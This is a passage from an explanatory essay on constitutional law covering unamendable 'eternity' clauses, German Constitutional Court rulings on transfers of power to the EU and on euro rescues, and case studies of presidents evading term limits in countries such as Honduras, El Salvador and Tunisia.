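Some lawyers accept this two-stage method, and others think parliament could take both steps in a single vote, since the result is the same. Roznai rejects both views, arguing that an eternity clause implicitly protects itself because it would otherwise be almost meaningless. He calls the two-stage method a "fraud upon the constitution".

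Portugal amended its own eternity clause in 1989. Its 1976 constitution listed principles that could not be amended, including collective ownership of the means of production, and parliament removed that one from the list. Nobody asked the constitutional court whether this was lawful. Few people would want Portugal to have kept a socialist economy forever, which is a good argument for protecting only what a people needs in order to reverse its decisions.

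The German clause is harder to get around. It forbids amendments "affecting" the protected principles, and deleting their only protection arguably affects them. In 2009 the Constitutional Court stated that no constitutional body has the power to change the principles, which leaves little room for repealing the clause first and amending the principles afterwards.

Drafters can also write an eternity clause that bars its own amendment, so that no further clause is needed to protect it. The American philosopher Peter Suber calls this self-entrenchment, and his *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the model wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended".

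British judges have discussed a real version of the problem. The Parliament Act 1911 lets the House of Commons pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords, but not a bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. In a 2005 case about fox hunting, several judges said the Commons could not use the Act to delete this exception and then postpone an election, but Lord Bingham thought it could.

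An eternity clause that a parliament adds by amendment may not bind later amendments. In March 1861, on the eve of the Civil War, the US Congress proposed an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress and later amendments from abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. Roznai thinks a later amendment could have repealed it anyway, because those who amend a constitution are like trustees, who cannot rewrite the terms of a trust to bind later trustees. France's 1884 ban on changing the republican form of government was also an amendment, so on his theory it could not bind the parliament of 1940. But he would still have grounds to reject that parliament's vote for Pétain, because the deputies handed over the power to make a whole new constitution.

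### Can a rule of change change itself?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that a constitution's amendment clause could not authorise its own replacement. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out a simplified version of his argument. Suppose the clause makes an amendment valid if, and only if, two-thirds of parliament vote for it. By a two-thirds vote, parliament replaces the clause with one that requires three-quarters. The argument then runs as follows:

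1. An amendment is valid if and only if it gets two-thirds.
2. The new clause got two-thirds.
3. So the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if it gets three-quarters.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, even though the new clause gets its validity from that premise. Ross concluded that an unwritten rule must lie behind the written one. Under this rule, people must obey the amending authority until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. He thought nobody could amend the unwritten rule.

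Ross did not accept that adding dates solves the problem. On that proposal, the two-thirds rule governs amendments until 31 December and the three-quarters rule governs them from 1 January, so the rules never conflict. Ross objected that a logical deduction does not take place over time, since the conclusion of a valid argument holds at the same moment as its premises.

Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, responds that Ross was wrong to treat legal change as a deduction. On Suber's view, a new amendment rule becomes law because officials and citizens accept it as law, whether or not anyone can derive it from the old rule without contradiction. This fits what happened in Britain in 1949, when the House of Commons used the Parliament Act 1911 to shorten the delay that Act let the Lords impose. British courts have accepted the change.

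If acceptance makes law, however, no rule is permanently safe, including an eternity clause. If Germans and their officials all came to treat Article 79(3) as obsolete, it would no longer be law. Hans Kelsen held the related view that a law could validly declare itself unamendable but would still lose its validity if people stopped obeying it.

A parliament may be able to change the majority that amendments require and still lack the power to abolish elections, so the puzzle does not settle whether eternity clauses are valid. The Indian Supreme Court drew this distinction in 1980, when it struck down a 1976 amendment, passed during Indira Gandhi's emergency rule, that declared parliament's amending power unlimited. The judges reasoned that the holder of a limited power cannot use that power to make it unlimited.

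### Gödel's worry

The logician Kurt Gödel studied the US constitution in the late 1940s for his citizenship hearing. He told his friend Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, that he had found inner contradictions in it and could show how somebody might legally set up a fascist regime. Morgenstern and Albert Einstein, his witnesses, urged him not to bring it up. But the examiner asked about the government of Austria, where Gödel had lived, and remarked that a dictatorship could not happen in America. In Morgenstern's account, which Roznai quotes, Gödel answered, "Oh, yes, I can prove it," and the examiner quickly changed the subject.

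Gödel had seen it happen in Austria, where Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss stopped parliament from meeting in March 1933 and began to govern by decree under an enabling act left over from the First World War.

Nobody knows what Gödel had found, because he left no explanation. Scholars suspect that it concerned Article V, the amendment clause of the US Constitution, which does not forbid amendments to itself. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, could ratify an amendment that let the president change the constitution by signature. The president could then lawfully abolish elections, the courts and Congress. If this is what he meant, he had found a gap rather than a contradiction. The main protection against such an amendment is the difficulty of getting 38 states to ratify it.

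The same method would only partly work for a German government. Article 79(3) does not list the two-thirds rule in Article 79(2), so parliament might be able to lower the requirement to a simple majority, though some lawyers would dispute that. Even then, it could not change the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

### Does Article 146 leave a way out?

Article 146, the last article of the Basic Law, provides that the Basic Law will cease to apply when "a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect". In 1949 the drafters expected this to happen when Germany reunited. In 1990, however, East Germany joined the existing state, and parliament reworded Article 146 but kept it.

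Roznai (2015), in *The Spectrum of Constitutional Amendment Powers*, argues that unamendable provisions limit the amending power but not the people's power to make a constitution, known as the constituent power. Article 146 of the Basic Law fits this theory well. In its 2009 judgment, the Constitutional Court described the article as confirming a right that existed before the Basic Law, and held that only the constituent power may give up the German state. The eternity clause therefore stops parliament from abolishing democracy, but might not stop the German people from doing so.

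It is unclear whether the people could use Article 146 to adopt a constitution without elections. The Court expressly left open whether the universal values of dignity, freedom and equality bind the people even when they lawfully replace the Basic Law. If these values do bind them, the people could use Article 146 to create a new democracy but not a dictatorship. Otherwise they could lawfully choose a dictatorship, as Kelsen's view would allow, provided that they made the decision themselves.

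The word "freely" in Article 146 sets some limit on either reading. Hitler's government held three national referendums between 1933 and 1938, including one that confirmed him as head of state, and none was free. A vote under Article 146 would need at least a secret ballot, a legal opposition, a free press and a real option to keep the Basic Law, so a government that had already silenced its critics could not hold one.

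Article 146 does not specify who may call such a vote, who drafts the new constitution or how large a majority must approve it. Parliament would probably have to set these rules, which would give politicians considerable influence over a decision the people are supposed to make.

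## Which powers may a democracy hand to another body?

An eternity clause stops a parliament from abolishing elections, but a parliament could keep elections and give away all the powers the winners would have used. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has had to decide when a transfer of powers goes that far, because Germany has transferred wide powers over trade, farming, competition and money to the European Union. The Court answered most fully in its judgment of 30 June 2009 on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the EU and let member states outvote one another on more subjects. The Court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty and set conditions for any further transfer of powers.

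Article 23 of Germany's Basic Law allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to the European Union by statute, with the Bundesrat's consent. A transfer that in effect changes the constitution needs the same two-thirds majorities as an amendment, and it must respect the eternity clause.

### Why the right to vote protects parliament's power

A German citizen can bring a constitutional complaint only over a violation of their own rights. The Basic Law doesn't mention a right to a powerful parliament, but the Federal Constitutional Court derived one from Article 38, which guarantees the right to elect the Bundestag.

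1. Germans rule themselves mainly by electing the Bundestag, which passes federal laws and chooses the chancellor.
2. Electing people who can decide nothing important is not self-rule. If an outside body set every tax and wrote every criminal law, Germans could still vote, but their votes would change very little.
3. The right to vote is therefore also a right that the Bundestag keep real power. Parliament violates it by giving away so much that a majority can no longer govern through elections.
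4. This right rests on human dignity, because nobody should live under a political authority that they can neither escape nor influence. It belongs to the core that Article 79(3) protects, which the Court calls the Basic Law's constitutional identity. Judges may not weigh it against other goods, such as prosperity.

The argument lets any German voter challenge a European treaty, as the constitutional lawyer Christoph Schönberger (2009) points out. Several scholars objected that the Court had turned a personal right into a general right to bring constitutional cases. In 2011 the judges acknowledged the criticism but kept their position. They had a good practical reason, because a parliament that has voted its power away is unlikely to challenge its own decision in court. In 1933 no German voter could have challenged the Enabling Act in a constitutional court.

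### The conditions on a transfer

A transfer of powers must be specific. The judges accepted that a treaty can only outline a programme, and that European institutions will interpret their own powers broadly. But the Bundestag may not give a blanket authorisation, because voters can hold its members responsible only for decisions those members have made.

The body receiving powers must not be able to define its own powers. The Treaty of Lisbon came close to allowing this in its "bridging clauses", which let EU leaders switch a subject from unanimous to majority voting without a new treaty. If they did this for company taxation, other countries could outvote Germany on it, even though the Bundestag had never voted to give up Germany's veto. The treaty gave each national parliament six months to object to such a switch, but Germany's Constitutional Court did not accept silence as consent. The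 German government may now agree to a switch only after parliament has passed a law approving it. If the treaty already defines the subject closely, parliament can approve the switch in a simpler form.

The statute on parliament's role in EU affairs lacked these safeguards, so the Court held up ratification until parliament passed a better one that September.

A transfer must also be revocable in principle. The EU treaties have no end date, but neither the EU nor its other members may stop Germany from leaving. Britain used its right to withdraw and left in January 2020.

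Joining a European federal state would be different, because Germany would give up its sovereignty permanently. The Court held that no parliamentary majority can make that decision and that the German people must make it directly.

These conditions would have ruled out the Scottish union of 1707, which the voters never approved, and Newfoundland's blanket grant of power in 1933.

The Court also considered what the Bundestag has to keep. It named five areas that it considered crucial to a democracy's ability to govern itself:

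- criminal law
- the use of force by police and army
- taxes, spending and borrowing
- welfare
- culturally sensitive matters such as family law, schools and religion

Parliament may transfer some powers in these areas, but should go no further than cross-border coordination requires. The rule for the army is stricter. The EU may set up joint command centres and buy weapons jointly, but only the Bundestag can approve sending German soldiers on a particular mission.

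Finally, the Court claimed the authority to enforce these limits. It can declare a European measure inapplicable in Germany if the EU has clearly exceeded its powers (acted *ultra vires*) or if the measure violates the Basic Law's constitutional identity. No other German court may make either finding.

### Lending money to other governments

During the euro crisis, the Bundestag granted a kind of power that the Lisbon judgment had barely discussed. In May 2010 it authorised the finance ministry to guarantee 22.4 billion euros in loans to Greece. Two weeks later it authorised much larger guarantees for a temporary fund that could help other euro countries. Together, the guarantees came to about 170 billion euros, more than half the annual federal budget.

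A loan guarantee transfers no legal power, and it costs nothing on the day parliament approves it. But if the borrowers default, Germany must pay, and a large enough bill could determine how much future parliaments can spend on schools or pensions. Other governments' decisions would then in effect have set the German budget.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 7 September 2011* (2011) state that the right to vote also protects the Bundestag's control of the budget. The judges wanted the Bundestag to remain "the master of its decisions", so it may not accept burdens of unpredictable size unless its consent is required before they arise. It also may not join a permanent arrangement that makes Germany liable for other states' free decisions. It must approve each large rescue separately and keep some influence over how the money is used.

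Parliament may still bind itself. Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing restricts future parliaments too, but the Court accepted it as a way of preserving their freedom to act in the long term. By the same reasoning, Germany may guarantee 20 billion euros for one country, even though it might lose the full amount. But a promise to pay whatever any euro country failed to repay would be unconstitutional, even if nobody ever called on it.

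The Federal Constitutional Court upheld both German laws, which capped the guarantees and specified their purpose. The law authorising the larger amount also set a time limit and required the borrower to agree to an economic programme. In *Constitutional complaints lodged against aid measures for Greece* (2011), the court held that judges should step in only when parliament has evidently gone beyond the outer limit of what the budget can bear. It accepted parliament's view that Germany could absorb even a total loss through higher revenue, spending cuts and long-term bonds.

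The Court changed one provision, which told the government to "strive" for agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee before giving a guarantee. The judges read this as a duty to obtain the committee's approval first. They also warned that their ruling was not a "blank cheque" for later rescues (Breidthardt 2011, *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts*), but they named no maximum figure, as a Bundestag research note pointed out.

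In February 2012 the Court considered the Bundestag's plan to let nine of its members approve urgent or confidential rescue measures on its behalf. The judges rejected most of the plan because voters had elected every member to decide on the budget.

### A permanent rescue fund

In 2012 the euro countries replaced the temporary fund with a permanent one, the European Stability Mechanism. Germany's share of its capital was about 190 billion euros. It had to pay in about 22 billion of that and provide the rest on demand. Thousands of people challenged this in court, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012) lists 11,717 co-complainants on a single complaint.

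The complainants argued that the treaty creating the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's bailout fund, was irreversible and that its cap on German payments was unclear. On 12 September 2012, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let the country ratify the treaty on two conditions. The treaty had to be read as ensuring that Germany could not owe more than its share unless its own representative agreed, and that the fund's secrecy rules could not stop the government from informing parliament. The member states confirmed both points in a joint declaration.

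The Court confirmed this result on 18 March 2014. It added that the Bundestag must always budget for possible payments, because a country that failed to pay on time would lose its vote in the fund. Germany held about 27 per cent of the votes, enough to block even an emergency decision, which needed 85 per cent. The Bundestag depended on this vote to control the fund's decisions.

The Court was less demanding about whether a commitment could be revoked. The same complainants had challenged a separate treaty on budget discipline, which contained no right to withdraw. The judges replied that under general international law countries can always leave a treaty by mutual agreement, and can leave on their own if circumstances change fundamentally. But a country that needs the others' agreement has less control than one that can leave without it, and governments have rarely escaped a treaty by pleading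 changed circumstances.

### The central bank's mandate

Germany gave the European Central Bank independence from politicians. Voters cannot dismiss its directors or instruct them, so the main democratic control is the Bank's mandate, which is above all to keep prices stable. If the Bank could set the limits of its own mandate, that control would disappear.

From March 2015 the European Central Bank and the national central banks bought more than two trillion euros of public-sector bonds to raise inflation towards 2 per cent. Critics said this was economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the member states. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the purchases in December 2018.

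On 5 May 2020 the German judges ruled, by seven votes to one, that both the Bank and the European Court of Justice had exceeded their powers. They found that the Bank had not shown that it had weighed the programme's goal against its side effects on savers, house prices and government debt, and that the European judges had let this pass. The German judges did not object to bond purchases as such, but unless the Bank supplied its reasons within three months, the German central bank would have to stop taking part.

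Germany's Constitutional Court had warned in its 2009 judgment that an institution could enlarge its powers by interpretation as well as by treaty change. In 2020 it applied this warning to the European Court of Justice, reasoning that if that court accepted almost any account the European Central Bank gave of its mandate, the Bank would in practice define its own powers.

The ruling had little practical effect. The Bank released documents explaining its reasoning, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. In *Breaking with Lisbon*, Knecht (2025) contrasts the ruling with a 2010 decision in which the same court set a high bar for finding that the EU had exceeded its powers. In 2020, Knecht writes, the German judges replaced the European court's assessment of proportionality with their own.

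No court that could settle such a dispute is neutral. If the European Court of Justice makes the final decision, an EU institution decides how far the EU's powers reach. If national courts do, the same rule could be valid in France and void in Germany, and other governments can use the same argument to reject EU law. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the ruling party had filled with its own appointees, rejected parts of EU law that European judges had used to protect the independence of Polish courts.

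### What the critics say

In *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*, Halberstam and Möllers (2009) attribute to the judges the basic assumption that European law is a secondary order, derived from the law of the member states. The states did create the EU by treaty, but that history doesn't settle how people may govern themselves now. A Bavarian already votes in state and federal elections, and neither vote makes the other less real. If the same person can also govern through a European vote, they don't simply lose a power when it moves to the EU.

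The Court's answer depended partly on its conclusion that the European Parliament did not represent a European people on equal terms. Small countries have far more seats per head there than large ones. In 2009 a Maltese member would have represented roughly 70,000 people and a German member about 850,000.

Bieber, in *An Association of Sovereign States*, objects that the Court used the word "democracy" in two unconnected senses. The judges found that the European Parliament fell short of a basic democratic requirement, but held that this did not make the treaty unconstitutional because the EU is not a state. The Court therefore used the standard to justify keeping powers in Berlin, but not to block the treaty. It could reply that a body with limited, revocable powers needs less democratic backing than a state does. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens as the EU's powers grow.

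The list of five core areas is harder to defend. Article 79(3) does not mention schools, welfare benefits or criminal law. The judges said that people had always considered these matters crucial, which describes European practice rather than a rule in the Basic Law. German states already run the schools, and nobody thinks that this deprives Germans of self-government at the federal level. The judges also said that the state need not keep any predetermined amount or type of power, which is hard to reconcile with a list of core areas.

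Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, partly defends its approach. In *The Democratic Costs of Constitutionalisation* (2015) he discusses two rulings by the European Court of Justice, which held in 1963 that people could rely on the EU's founding treaty directly in national courts, and in 1964 that the treaty overrode national law. The treaties contain detailed economic rules that most countries would put in ordinary statutes. When European judges interpret one of these rules broadly, no parliament can correct them by passing a new law, because changing a treaty requires every member state's agreement.

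Grimm's argument supports the Court's concern about powers that grow through interpretation, and it does not depend on the list of core areas. But unlike the Court, he would keep only genuinely constitutional rules in the treaties and turn the rest into ordinary EU law, which elected politicians could change. This would give voters back some control without returning any power to the member states.

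### The Court softens its position

In 2020 the EU agreed to borrow up to 750 billion euros, at 2018 prices, for recovery from the pandemic. It will repay the money by 2058, so the debt will affect parliaments not yet elected. If some countries failed to contribute their share, the EU could temporarily ask Germany and others for more.

On 6 December 2022 the German judges upheld the plan. The borrowing had a ceiling, a purpose and a deadline, so it fitted the 2011 rules better than its size suggests. The Court had serious doubts about whether the treaties allowed it, but approved it because any violation was not obvious. Knecht describes this as a return to the more deferential approach of 2010. Peter Müller, the only dissenting judge, accused his colleagues of retreating from real review of whether the EU had exceeded its powers.

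The next case concerned elections to the European Parliament. In 2011 the Court had struck down a German rule that gave no seats to parties with less than 5 per cent of the vote, and in 2014 it had struck down a 3 per cent threshold. It reasoned that the Parliament could work with many small parties, since no government depended on its continued support. In 2018 the EU adopted a minimum threshold of 2 per cent for large countries, and Die Partei, a small satirical party, challenged Germany's consent to it.

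On 6 February 2024 the judges unanimously dismissed the challenge. The result surprised few lawyers, because the treaties expressly let the EU set rules for these elections. But Knecht finds that the reasoning departs from the Lisbon judgment in two ways. The Court accepted without objection that the European Parliament represents the EU's citizens directly. It also held that Germany shares responsibility for keeping that parliament able to function, whereas the Lisbon judgment had used Germany's responsibility for European integration mainly as a reason for restraint.

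Knecht infers the first of these breaks largely from what the judges left out, and he concedes that they may simply have given a short answer to an easy case. They also kept both powers of review the court had claimed in 2009. He thinks changes in personnel help explain the friendlier tone. The last judge who had taken part in the Lisbon judgment left in 2020, and two influential sceptics, Müller and Peter Huber, have since left.

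Armin von Bogdandy, a specialist in European law, goes further in *How a Paradoxical Protection of Democracy Can Fade Away* (2026). He argues that the Lisbon judgment's reasoning was faulty from the start and that its authority has eroded significantly. In his view, politicians and the Court have since taken major steps towards integration in areas that the judgment tried to close off. Knecht works at the research institute that von Bogdandy has long directed, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement between two unconnected scholars would.

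The evidence supports von Bogdandy better on the protected areas than on the basic conditions. Joint borrowing on this scale affects public finance, one of the five areas on the 2009 list. But no ruling has allowed the EU to define its own powers or prevent Germany from leaving, or allowed Germany to accept unlimited liability. The judges wrote the list without a clear basis in the Basic Law, so later judges can relax it without an amendment.

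### Telling delegation from abdication in court

The table applies the Court's rules to five possible grants. Its results are predictions, since the judges have not ruled on these exact proposals.

| Proposed grant | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee up to 20 billion euros for one country for three years, with parliament approving payments | The amount, purpose and period are fixed | Allowed |
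| Let EU leaders move company tax to majority voting | Germany could lose its veto without a vote in parliament | Allowed if a German law approves the switch first |
| Cover all unpaid debts of euro countries permanently | Other governments would decide what Germany owes | Void |
| Let the EU order German soldiers abroad | The Bundestag must approve each mission | Void |
| Join a European federal state | Germany could not take its sovereignty back | Only by a direct vote of the people |

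Judges can apply most of these tests by reading the documents to see, for example, whether a guarantee has a maximum or whether a treaty requires parliament's consent to a new step. They can therefore recognise an open-ended grant before anyone has abused it, without guessing at the recipient's intentions, which they often have to do when deciding whether to ban a party.

The size of a guarantee is much harder to judge. The Court could not say at what amount a capped guarantee would leave parliament with nothing to decide, so it accepted parliament's estimate unless it was obviously wrong. The complainants of 2011 feared that rescues Germany could afford individually would gradually commit it to paying for everyone. The judges agreed that they had to consider the combined effect of such measures but saw no sign yet of an irreversible process, though a court that waits for clear evidence of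 one may find it only when it is too late to reverse.

Requiring parliament's consent also achieves little if members do not exercise that power. In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled Germany's approval of a European patent court because the Bundestag had needed a two-thirds majority of all its members and only about 35 were present. Parliament voted again that November with enough members present. It is harder to check whether members understood what they were approving than whether they attended. In a 2014 case before the same court, the complainants said that the Bundestag had received the plan to rescue Cyprus, with 26 attachments, only three days before the vote and had relied on estimates that the German government had not checked.

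Germany's legal right to leave the EU would also be hard to use. Britain took more than three and a half years to leave after its referendum, even though it had kept its own currency. Germany would also have to replace the euro, in which its citizens hold their savings and its companies have written their contracts. The Court's rule that a transfer must be revocable "in principle" guarantees the Bundestag's right to take its powers back, but it does not require anyone to keep the staff, institutions or currency needed to do so.

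## Do unamendable provisions hold when a government wants to break them?

An unamendable provision has seldom stopped a government that controlled the courts. In 2015 Honduran judges set one aside, in 2022 Tunisia's president replaced the constitution that contained another, and in 2025 El Salvador's parliament ignored a third. The results are better but uneven where courts have stayed independent. Senegal's president obeyed the judges who enforced such a provision in 2024, but Niger's president dismissed the judges who did so in 2009.

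Most of the modern cases concern presidential term limits. Many countries that have lived under strongmen limit presidents' time in office because a president who has run the police, the budget and state television for ten years is hard to beat at the polls. A democracy can do without term limits, and Germany and Britain have none for their heads of government. Breaking a term limit therefore does not end self-government, but it can make the president much harder to vote out.

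### France, 1884 to 1944

On 14 August 1884 the French parliament added a sentence to the constitution that forbade any proposal to revise "the republican form of government", a much vaguer thing to protect than a date. Royalists had held a majority in parliament a decade earlier, and the same law barred members of France's former ruling families from the presidency, according to the online law school UNJF. French courts did not test statutes against the constitution at the time, so nobody outside parliament could enforce the ban.

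The law parliament passed for Pétain on 10 July 1940 did not mention abolishing the republic, so Verpeaux argues in *La fin de la IIIème République et IVème République* that it did not directly violate the ban. On paper, it gave the power to issue a new constitution to "the government of the Republic". The next day Pétain made himself head of state and repealed the article on electing a president, but a republic can exist without a president. The constitution he planned to announce in November 1943 would even have given the head of state the title President of the Republic.

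This argument works only if "republican form" means the absence of a king. Verpeaux also considers a wider reading that includes republican principles such as equal citizenship and the separation of powers. Pétain's government rejected those principles, for instance in its laws against Jews. The sentence of 1884 did not specify which reading was right, and no court in 1940 could decide the question.

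After the Allied landings in Normandy, General de Gaulle's provisional government issued the *Ordonnance du 9 août 1944 relative au rétablissement de la légalité républicaine* (1944), which declared that in law the Republic had never ceased to exist. The ordinance annulled the constitutional acts, laws and regulations issued in mainland France after 16 June 1940, the day Pétain took office. It did not mention the ban of 1884, and de Gaulle objected to Pétain's government mainly because it had signed the armistice. Verpeaux finds the legal argument for the 16 June date very weak but the political reasons pressing. The date let de Gaulle refuse an orderly handover from Pétain and helped France take its place among the victors.

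But four years of law could not just disappear, so the ordinance required the government to annul each act by name. It began with the law of 10 July 1940, Pétain's constitutional acts, and the measures that set up special courts, imposed forced labour for the enemy or discriminated against Jews. Everything else that Pétain's government had enacted stayed in force for the time being, and Article 9 provisionally validated administrative decisions made since June 1940. The fiction also created a moral problem. If Pétain's government had never legally been France, the French state was not responsible for its crimes, and French presidents held this position until Jacques Chirac abandoned it in 1995.

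Instead of restoring the old constitution, the provisional government asked voters in October 1945 whether the assembly they were electing should write a new one, and they agreed. The ban of 1884 did not prevent Pétain's dictatorship and played almost no part in ending it.

### Honduras, 2009 to 2015

Article 239 of the 1982 Honduran constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term in their lives, and Article 374 barred amendments to this limit. Anyone who proposed changing it was to lose public office at once and stay out for ten years. Article 42 stripped citizenship from anyone who promoted a president's re-election.

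In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras organised a non-binding vote on whether to call a constituent assembly, and continued after courts ruled it illegal. His opponents believed he wanted to remove the term limit, which he never admitted. On 28 June soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress declared that he had forfeited the presidency under Article 239. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, concludes that both sides broke the constitution, since Congress had no power to impeach a president and the army could not legally deport one.

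The politicians who had defended the limit against Zelaya soon wanted to be rid of it. In late 2012 Congress replaced four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, again without any power to do so. On 22 April 2015 the chamber ruled on complaints from a former president and fifteen legislators of the governing National Party. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, describe reasoning that comes down to three steps:

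1. Punishing people for proposing re-election violates their freedom of expression.
2. Article 239, which contains one of these punishments, is therefore inapplicable as a whole, including the one-term limit.
3. Article 374 now protects a rule with no legal effect, so it has no effect either.

The first step is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because the judges could have struck out the punishments and kept the limit. They also hinted at the basic structure doctrine, which India's Supreme Court had used against amendments, but the term limit was in the original 1982 constitution. One judge reportedly tried to withdraw his vote the next day, but his colleagues refused to let him. A single dissent would have sent the case to the full Supreme Court.

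President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017. Although Hondurans had lost their term limit, they could still replace their government. They elected Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, to succeed Hernández, and he left office in January 2022.

### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's constitution of 1983 had even more safeguards. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions against re-election. One barred a president from staying in office "even for one more day" after his five-year term. Under another, any breach of the rule that presidents must alternate "compels insurrection". Article 248 forbade amendments to the provisions on alternation. President Nayib Bukele and his party took four years to overcome all these safeguards.

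El Salvador's new assembly, which had a large pro-Bukele majority, first met on 1 May 2021. That day it dismissed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed replacements without following the constitutional procedure. In September the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run again, reasoning that the ban applied only to his predecessor. Bukele won a second term in February 2024.

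Amending the constitution still required the votes of two successive legislatures, which should give voters a chance to intervene in between. The outgoing assembly avoided this check by approving a change to Article 248 on 29 April 2024, after voters had already chosen its successor. The new assembly ratified the change in January 2025, which allowed a single legislature to amend the constitution. But the new version of Article 248 still forbade changes to the rules on re-election.

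The assembly changed those rules anyway on 31 July 2025, by 57 votes to 3, in three hours and forty-seven minutes. No independent court was left to hear a challenge. Presidents may now run as often as they like, their terms last six years instead of five, and there is no runoff if nobody wins half the vote. According to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025), the assembly also cut Bukele's current term short so that the next election falls in 2027.

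No insurrection followed. LatinNews' *El Salvador* (2025) attributes the muted reaction to a weak opposition, the stifling of dissent and the timing, just before a long national holiday. Bukele's popularity was another reason, since his mass arrests had broken the gangs that used to terrorise much of the country. Olmedo cites survey figures showing that 67.3 per cent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him, but 57.9 per cent thought they might suffer for criticising him or the government. That fear makes it hard to know how much of the confidence was sincere.

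### Tunisia, 2014 to 2022

Tunisians wrote their 2014 constitution after overthrowing Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had abolished presidential term limits in 2002. Article 75 allowed two five-year terms and forbade any amendment that would increase their number or length. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, a worldwide survey by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), uses the constitution as an example of one designed to prevent a repeat of what Ben Ali had done. Another article prohibited amendments that reduced the rights the constitution guaranteed.

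A constitutional court was supposed to enforce Tunisia's constitution, but the parties in parliament could never agree on its members, so it did not exist when President Kais Saied seized power. On 25 July 2021 he invoked the constitution's emergency article, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. The article required parliament to remain in session and would have allowed the court, had it existed, to rule after thirty days on whether the emergency should continue. Many Tunisians were tired of a quarrelsome parliament and celebrated in the streets. That September Saied gave himself the power to legislate by decree, and in 2022 he dissolved parliament and dismissed 57 judges.

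He then bypassed the unamendable provisions by replacing the constitution instead of amending it. In a referendum on 25 July 2022, almost 95 per cent voted for a new text that gave the president far more power, but fewer than a third of registered voters took part. The new constitution kept the two-term limit and the ban on extending it, but Saied could weaken the institutions that could restrain him without changing either. In October 2024 he won a second term with about 90 per cent of the vote, after most of his serious rivals had been disqualified or jailed.

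### Courts that said no

Niger's 1999 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms and made the limit unamendable. In May 2009, with his second term about to end, President Mamadou Tandja announced a referendum to give himself three more years while he prepared a constitution without term limits. The Constitutional Court advised that this was illegal, and in June it formally ruled so. Tandja, who had already dissolved parliament, replaced the judges, took emergency powers and held the referendum in August. The opposition boycotted it, and officials reported a 90 per cent yes vote.

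As Versteeg and colleagues recount, trade unions and other groups organised protests, West African governments suspended Niger from their regional organisation, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. On 18 February 2010 the army overthrew Tandja. It held elections in 2011 under a new constitution, which again made the two-term limit unamendable. The next president, Mahamadou Issoufou, left office on time in 2021, but soldiers overthrew his successor two years later. The court's ruling had given Tandja's opponents a clear legal case against him, but it took a coup to remove him. A constitution cannot rely on coup leaders to hold elections and give up power.

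Senegal's unamendable provision held. In February 2024, President Macky Sall called off a presidential election three weeks before it was due. Parliament then passed a law moving it to December and keeping him in office in the meantime, after police had removed opposition members from the chamber. Senegal's constitution makes the length of the president's term unamendable, and on 15 February the Constitutional Council annulled both the law and Sall's decree. Sall accepted the ruling. The election took place on 24 March, and on 2 April he handed power to Bassirou Diomaye Faye, an opposition candidate who had been in prison until ten days before the vote. Sall was not running again, so he had less to lose by obeying than Tandja did.

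Some courts have blocked constitutional changes without an unamendable provision to rely on. In Colombia, President Álvaro Uribe had already amended the constitution once to win a second term. In 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked the referendum he wanted on a third. Seven of the nine judges found procedural faults, and five held that the change was so fundamental that it would replace the constitution, which only a constituent assembly could do. Uribe stepped down even though he was very popular.

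In Kenya, President Uhuru Kenyatta backed a large package of constitutional amendments that would have created a prime minister and 70 new constituencies. The High Court blocked it in May 2021, borrowing India's basic structure doctrine, and the Court of Appeal agreed that August. In March 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine but still stopped the package, because the president had used an amendment procedure reserved for citizens. Kenyatta accepted the ruling, so the procedural rule was enough to stop the package without the doctrine. He left office after that year's election.

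### How often presidents evade term limits

Versteeg and colleagues looked at every presidential term limit due to take effect between 2000 and August 2018. They found 234 expiry dates in 106 countries and 60 attempts to get around the limit. About a third of presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay on. None ignored the constitution outright. The table sorts the attempts by main method.

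| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask judges to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and control him | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

The count of successes is slightly too high because it includes Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal. Judges let him run for a third term in 2012, but he lost the election.

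All sixteen attempts to abolish presidential term limits by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add just one term failed. This is probably because only presidents who already dominated parliament tried to abolish the limit, so the figures are not evidence that abolishing a limit is easier than adding a term.

Colombia's court was the only one that stopped a president, and judges helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful evasions. Popular resistance was much more effective, accounting for twelve of the fifteen failed amendments. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned down the parliament building before members could vote to let Blaise Compaoré run again, and the army then made him resign after 27 years in power. In Malawi, a 2002 amendment to abolish term limits fell three votes short. By the time President Bakili Muluzi tried again, asking for one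 extra term, churches, students, business owners and foreign donors had united against him.

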